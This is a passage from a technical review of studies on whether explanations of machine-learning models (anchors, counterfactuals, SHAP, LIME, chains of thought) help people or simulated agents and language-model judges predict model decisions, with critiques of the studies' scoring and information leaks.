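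In an exploratory follow-up analysis that accounted for whether the AI was right, Cau and Spano found a stronger effect of counterfactuals (p = .0015). The effect was +0.87 in the statistical model's units, with an adjustment of −0.84 for loans on which the AI was right. If wrong predictions were the reference case, as seems likely from these numbers, counterfactuals helped people reject bad advice and made almost no difference when the advice was good. This pattern is useful if it holds up, but a new experiment needs to confirm it.

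The AI's stated confidence had a much clearer effect. Participants agreed with the AI on about 84% of loans when its confidence was high and 61% when it was low, and they rated the high-confidence decisions about 0.4 points easier on a seven-point scale. But the AI was right on only two of the four high-confidence loans in the test and on three of the four low-confidence ones. Across all eight loans, participants with an AI were right 52% of the time, whereas accepting every prediction would have made them right 62.5% of the time.

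Cau and Spano's result on confidence concerns the number the AI displayed. They did not measure how confident participants were in their own decisions, so it remains unknown whether anchors or counterfactuals made people surer of themselves.

Participants found the counterfactuals significantly harder to understand than the SHAP weights. Twelve people called the anchors useful and easy to understand, while another 12 found them hard to understand or short on reasoning. One participant complained that some rules contained more information than others, which made the decisions harder. Anchors tend to be longest for borderline cases, so people are likely to get the most complicated rules for the applications on which they most need help.

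Cau and Spano describe a 2022 study by Wang and Yin in which people predicted re-arrest with the help of feature weights, similar cases or counterfactuals. For participants who knew something about the subject, weights that showed each feature's contribution met the most requirements, including understanding and well-placed trust. In an earlier stock-trading experiment by Cau and colleagues, people were more likely to follow wrong AI advice given with high confidence if they saw similar examples than if they saw rules or feature weights. Rules may therefore help make people more critical of advice, even if they don't make decisions more accurate overall.

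### Picking out the features a model used

Delaunay (2024), in *Explainability for Machine Learning Models*, describes an experiment that varied both the type of explanation and how it was displayed. The 280 participants judged people's risk of obesity or of committing another crime, with the help of an AI. Each saw feature weights, an if-then rule, a counterfactual or no explanation. Half of those who got an explanation saw it as a bar chart and half as a bulleted list. This made seven groups of 20 for each risk.

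The charts gave more detail than an ordinary anchor by showing how much each condition raised confidence in the prediction when the conditions were added in a particular order. In one example, the rule was "a family history of obesity, aged 23 to 26 and no physical activity". The first condition alone gave 50% confidence in the prediction "obese", the second raised it to 71% and the third to 90%.

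For each of four cases, participants made their own prediction, saw the AI's prediction with any explanation, and then selected from a list the features they thought the AI had used. Afterwards they could revise their prediction. Delaunay scored the selected features in two ways. Precision was the share of selected features that also appeared in the explanation, and recall was the share of features in the explanation that the participant had selected. If someone chose three features and only one was among the two in the explanation, precision was 1/3 and recall was 1/2. (This precision concerns a participant's list and has nothing to do with rule precision.)

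For obesity, the rule group had a median precision of 0.9, compared with just over 0.5 for the feature-weight group and about 0.3 for the counterfactual group, which did no better than the group without explanations. The type of explanation also affected precision for re-arrest. It affected recall only for obesity, where text worked better than charts for rules and feature weights but worse for counterfactuals.

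These results show that people can easily identify which features a rule mentions. They are weaker evidence that people understood the AI. Delaunay scored answers against the explanation, so a participant who copied every feature from a wrong explanation would have received a perfect score.

The features counted as correct also depended on the type of explanation. In one obesity case, the weights highlighted family history, eating between meals, high-calorie food, transport and monitoring of calories, while the counterfactual changed only family history and physical activity. Someone in the counterfactual group who named the five features highlighted by the weights would have got a precision of 1/5, although all five would have been correct in the weights group. This scoring is particularly unfair to counterfactuals, because the AI may well have used features that the counterfactual leaves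 unchanged.

People's own judgements differed less clearly between explanation types. In the obesity cases, participants given rules reported the best understanding while looking at the explanations, but no such difference appeared in the re-arrest cases. The questionnaire at the end showed no significant difference between explanation types in either set of cases.

Rawshan and colleagues call the task of identifying important features "attribution simulation" and distinguish it from predicting the output. They cite a 2021 comparison of rule-based and example-based explanations by van der Waa and colleagues as an example of attribution simulation. The distinction matters for anchors because a reader shown the anchor "not" and "bad" can immediately name both words as important without being able to predict the model's output for a sentence that lacks one of them.

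### Explanations that are easy to understand and easy to misread

To support their results, Cau and Spano cite a study of how people over-interpret explanations. The study compared descriptions of the model's architecture, pictures of its decision surface, counterfactuals and feature importance. The researchers tested people separately on the information an explanation gives and on further conclusions it doesn't support.

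Feature importance and decision-surface pictures were easy to understand, but people were especially likely to draw unsupported conclusions from them. Participants were appropriately confident when the explanation contained the answer, but tended to be overconfident when they misread it. Asking people whether an explanation is clear would not detect these misreadings, because the clearest explanations were also among the most misleading.

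A decision-surface picture maps a model's predictions. If the axes are age and income, one colour might mark the applicants the model accepts and another those it rejects, with the decision boundary where the colours meet. If the model uses eleven features, a two-feature map has to fix the other nine or average over them, so a reader who applies it to someone with a different credit history may wrongly predict the model's decision.

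A boundary path gives much less information than a decision-surface picture because it shows only a few edits. Readers may wrongly assume that those edits are the only way to change the prediction. With a decision-surface picture, they may instead forget about the features it leaves out. These mistakes are different enough that we can't tell from the results for decision-surface pictures how often people misread paths. The counterfactuals in the study are closer to a path's last step, but they also lack the intermediate edits and scores.

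### How close these tests come to the 2020 comparison

Of these studies, only the one by Rawshan and colleagues directly tests whether people can predict a model's output or find an edit that changes it. The others concern how people use rules and counterfactuals, and a good result in them doesn't imply that people can predict the model better.

None of these studies should count as a repeat of the 2020 test of boundary paths either. The nearest equivalent is the DiCE condition in the loan study. Participants in that condition saw three finished records, without a sequence of edits or evidence margins, and used them to make their own decision.

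| Study | Task | Explanations | Participants | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rawshan and colleagues, forward | Predict the network's class | Global decision tree, global weights, or either at random | 340 | Having the tree in view raised accuracy by 11 to 15 points over memory; the better format depended on the data |
| Rawshan and colleagues, counterfactual | Change one attribute to flip the network's class | The same | The same 340 | Weights beat rules on wines, 43.6% to 26.8%; no significant difference on mushrooms |
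| Cau and Spano | Accept or reject a loan | Anchors, DiCE counterfactuals, SHAP weights or similar cases | 288 | No explanation significantly improved accuracy in the main test; counterfactuals came closest |
| Delaunay | Select the features the AI used | Rules, counterfactuals or feature weights, as charts or text | 280 | Rules gave the highest precision for obesity; counterfactuals did no better than no explanation |

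## Tests that replace the participants with trained models

If an explanation doesn't help people predict a model's decisions, it may lack the information they need or present it in a form they can't use. Researchers can't distinguish these cases from a human study alone. One way to distinguish them is to train a second model on the same explanations, because it can learn from hundreds of examples, which would tire a person. If the second model can't learn to predict the first model's decisions either, the information is probably missing.

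### How SimEvals works

Chen, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation*, developed a test of this kind called SimEvals (simulated evaluations). They call the machine that takes the participant's place the agent. The test has three steps:

1. Generate pairs of shown information and correct answer. In forward simulation, the agent sees a record x and the explanation E(x, f) of the model's prediction for it, and the correct answer is that prediction, f(x).
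2. Train an agent on some of these pairs. The agent is a small neural network, and nobody tells it how to read the explanation.
3. Measure the agent's accuracy on new items.

In SimEvals, Chen and colleagues train a separate agent for each explanation method and one that sees no explanation, then compare the agents' accuracy. Each agent learns to use the explanations during training, whereas the simulated users in the 2018 anchor study followed reading rules written by that study's researchers. Chen and colleagues intend the test as an inexpensive way to choose explanations for a human study, and they warn against using an agent's accuracy to predict how well people will do.

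### Forward simulation on the Adult data

The table shows how often agents predicted the model's output for new Adult records, for each number of training examples. The figures after ± are standard errors over three repetitions.

| Explanation | 16 examples | 32 | 100 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME, full display | 94.2% ± 3.3 | 99.8% ± 0.2 | 100% | 100% |
| LIME, weights only | 86.3% ± 5.5 | 90.8% ± 1.7 | 91.8% ± 1.2 | 96.3% ± 0.2 |
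| SHAP | 94.5% ± 2.6 | 97.3% ± 0.3 | 99.1% ± 0.6 | 99.3% ± 0.5 |
| Anchor | 89.2% ± 2.0 | 93.5% ± 3.4 | 94.7% ± 2.5 | 93.7% ± 1.5 |
| None | 82.3% ± 1.3 | 83.7% ± 1.5 | 85.7% ± 1.8 | 88.7% ± 0.4 |

Chen and colleagues compare these results with the 2020 human accuracies on the same data, which were 81.9% with LIME, 75.8% with anchors and 70.7% before people saw explanations. They conclude that the agents reproduce the human ranking.

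This match is weak support for the method. The 2020 study did not establish that LIME was better than anchors, and three conditions can be ranked in only six ways, so the rankings could easily match by chance. The human figures also combine forward and counterfactual simulation, although Chen and colleagues present them as forward simulation.

### Explanations that contain the answer

The bigger problem is that the agent receives the explanation for the same record whose decision it has to predict, whereas Hase and Bansal kept their 16 explained examples out of the forward test.

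An appendix to the SimEvals paper confirms that LIME revealed the answer. The agent received the full LIME display from 2020, which contained the weights, the baseline, their sum and the fitted model's prediction, so it only had to learn which number to read to reach 100%. SHAP values have a similar problem, because they add up to the model's output. Chen and colleagues acknowledge both facts and added the weights-only version of LIME, but they kept the full display in their main comparison.

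For anchors, by contrast, the researchers gave the agent the rule's conditions but not its prediction. If they had included the prediction, the agent could have scored 100% with anchors too. When the agent doesn't get LIME's prediction either, anchors are about 3 points ahead with 16, 32 or 100 training examples, and LIME is 2.6 points ahead with 1,000. All four differences are within two standard errors, so LIME's clear lead over anchors in the main comparison seems to come from how the researchers encoded the explanations.

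The conditions help even though they only repeat facts from the record, because the agent can learn from which facts the search selected. For example, if "never married" mostly appears in anchors for low-income predictions, that condition is a clue to the answer. Participants in the 2020 forward test had no such clue because they never saw anchors for the test records.

The agents without explanations also had an easier task than people did. After 16 examples they answered correctly 82.3% of the time, about as often as the 2020 participants did after seeing LIME. The sampling procedure that Chen and colleagues describe doesn't balance the records by whether the model was right, so an agent could do well just by learning who tends to earn more.

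These results therefore can't explain the weak results with human participants in 2020. They show that an explanation contains information about the prediction it explains, but the tests didn't check whether 16 explanations contain enough to predict a new record.

### Why boundary paths and composites are missing

Chen and colleagues did not re-implement the boundary, prototype and composite methods because, they said, none of them had outperformed LIME or anchors in 2020. That is not quite accurate, since the estimated gain on the Adult data was slightly larger with boundary paths than with anchors, and on the reviews both prototypes and the composite were ahead of LIME and anchors. None of these differences is reliable, but they give no reason to keep anchors and drop the other three.

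A trained agent could be most informative for the methods with weak human results. The composite, for example, may contain useful information that people couldn't absorb from such a crowded display. The forward test as designed could not have settled this, because an agent could have read the answer from LIME's prediction, which the composite includes, or from the evidence margin of the original input, which appears at the start of a full boundary path.

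A test modelled on the 2020 counterfactual simulation would avoid the problem, because the agent would have to predict the output for an edited version of the explained record. The encoding would be simple for tables. Chen and colleagues suggest representing a counterfactual explanation by placing the altered record's values next to the original's. They warn that an agent may benefit from complexity that would overwhelm a person, so a high score for the composite would still need to be checked with people.

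### Two experiments with people

Chen and colleagues also ran two experiments on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Each had 80 participants, 20 per condition, who answered 15 practice questions with feedback and then 15 test questions without it. Neither experiment included anchors or forward simulation.

In the first experiment, participants saw a piece of furniture's height, length and predicted price, and said whether the predicted price would rise if the item were longer. In the second, they looked at plots summarising 1,000 predictions and judged whether the average age had replaced the real ages of some high earners in the training data. One condition in each experiment used a generalised additive model (GAM), which computes a separate contribution for each feature and adds them up. The table gives accuracy, with 95% intervals for people. The agents in the first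 task had 1,000 training examples.

| Explanation | Price, agent | Price, people | Data fault, agent | Data fault, people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 99.7% | 69.4% ± 12.4 | 75.9% | 48.0% ± 5.4 |
| SHAP | 64.9% | 41.4% ± 6.1 | 100% | 67.4% ± 11.5 |
| GAM | 63.5% | 45.7% ± 7.2 | 100% | 64.4% ± 7.2 |
| None | 60.3% | 48.6% ± 5.6 | 67.3% | 40.7% ± 5.2 |

On the price task, people did significantly better with LIME than in any other condition. On the data-fault task, they did significantly better with SHAP and GAM than with LIME or no explanation. In both tasks, the explanations with the highest agent scores were the ones that helped people, which is better evidence for SimEvals than the comparison with 2020.

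The price task shows why LIME and SHAP can differ so much. Suppose that length contributes −(length − 12.5)² to the price, and that lengths are spread evenly between 7.5 and 17.5. The average contribution is then about −8.3. At lengths of 11.5 and 13.5 the contribution is −1, so the SHAP value is +7.3 at both. But a slight increase in length raises the price at 11.5 and lowers it at 13.5. A LIME weight approximates the local slope, which is +2 at 11.5 and −2 at 13.5, so its sign matches the direction of the price change.

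Here, testing both agents and people shows whether an explanation lacked the necessary information or people failed to use it, which a human study alone leaves open. With SHAP, even an agent with 1,000 examples reached only 65%, so the explanation lacked the information. With LIME, an agent reached 93% after four examples, so the information was there, but many people failed to use it. People's scores with LIME varied widely, with a standard deviation of 28 points. If 40% of them had mastered the rule and the rest had guessed, the average would have been 70%, close to the actual result.

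In pilot studies, participants struggled when an item had three or more features, so the final version used only two. A more detailed definition of the importance scores made things worse, because many participants thought a positive score for length meant a longer item would have a higher price. That reading is correct for LIME but not for SHAP.

A low agent score can also be misleading. When Chen and colleagues replaced the neural network with an agent made of decision trees, the agent's accuracy with LIME was 48% after 16 examples and 99.6% after 64. An agent's failure is evidence of missing information only if the agent has had enough examples to learn from.

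### Language models as judges

Newer tests often replace the trained agent with a language model, called a judge, which needs no special training because it can read an explanation as text. The models being explained are usually language models too, and they explain themselves in words. They may write out their reasoning before answering (a chain of thought) or justify an answer after giving it (a post-hoc explanation).

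In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) tested both judges and people. They asked three language models yes-or-no questions that require some general knowledge, such as whether Aristotle used a laptop. Each judge or participant saw a question and a model's answer, then predicted that model's answer to an altered question, first without the model's explanation and then with it.

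Explanations raised accuracy by about 30 percentage points for the weaker judge, GPT-3.5, and by about 15 for the stronger one, GPT-4.1. The 28 human volunteers, who saw only GPT-4's explanations, improved from 61.4% to 63.4%. With 700 answers in each round, a gain this small could easily be chance. The volunteers' average confidence rose much more, from 3.2 to 4.4 on a five-point scale.

Much of the judges' gain comes from the scoring, which counted declining to answer as wrong. Judges could decline, but people had to choose. In one condition with GPT-4's chains of thought, the weaker judge's accuracy rose from 48% to 81%, but the share of questions it answered also rose, from 57% to 91%. On the questions it answered, its accuracy rose only from 84% to 88%. If it had flipped a coin whenever it declined, the gain would have been about 16 points instead of 33.

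The judges were also poor substitutes for individual people. Random guessing would match a participant's prediction half the time. The weaker judge matched 60.1% of the time without explanations and 59.1% with them, and the stronger judge averaged about 57% in both rounds.

*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, from June 2026, compares self-explanations with verbalised feature attributions, which state in a sentence which parts of the input most influenced the answer. Three small language models answered questions about Wikipedia passages. GPT-5-mini, acting as the judge in place of human participants, then predicted each model's answer to another question about the same passage, for 1,204 pairs of questions. The table gives the range of gains across the three models, counting a prediction as correct only if it matched the model's answer exactly.

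| Explanation | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Chain of thought | 18.4 to 24.0 |
| Most influential sentence, quoted | 9.9 to 16.9 |
| Most influential sentence and word | 8.1 to 8.9 |
| Post-hoc explanation | 2.8 to 4.5 |
| Attribution rewritten by a language model | 1.7 to 2.4 |
| Most influential word | −1.1 to 0.6 |

These gains may partly reflect the same kind of leak as in SimEvals. The judge's prompt, as printed in the appendix, doesn't include the passage, so an explanation that quotes or paraphrases the passage gives the judge facts it can use to answer the second question itself. Even a randomly chosen sentence improved predictions of Llama 3's answers by 4.5 points, compared with 16.9 for the most influential sentence. Chains of thought from the other two models improved them by 19.0 and 22.8 points, compared with 24.0 for Llama 3's own. Most of the benefit therefore came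 from information about the passage rather than anything specific to the model.

The results also depended on the judge. With DeepSeek-R1 as the judge, the gain from the quoted sentence for Llama 3 fell from 16.9 points to 3.9. Chains of thought still helped most. The two judges made identical predictions for only 53% of the questions with chains of thought and 29% with quoted sentences.

A second test in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* is closer to the 2020 forward test. A smaller "student" model learned to imitate each model's answers, with or without learning its explanations, and then answered new questions without seeing any explanations. Chains of thought improved the student's imitation of Llama 3 by 15.3 points and of Mistral by 3.3. Quoted sentences made almost no difference, so their advantage depended on the judge seeing them.

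A judge may also ignore the explanations and do the original task itself. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) reports that many of the judges' predictions stayed the same whether or not the prompt contained examples and explanations. On film reviews chosen so that the explained model was right exactly half the time, every judge matched that model on only 45% to 53% of the reviews, as expected if the judges were classifying the reviews correctly instead of predicting the model's mistakes. The paper also points out that similar answers across prompts don't prove that a judge ignored the explanations. However, a judge that had learned the model's errors from them should have scored well above 50%.
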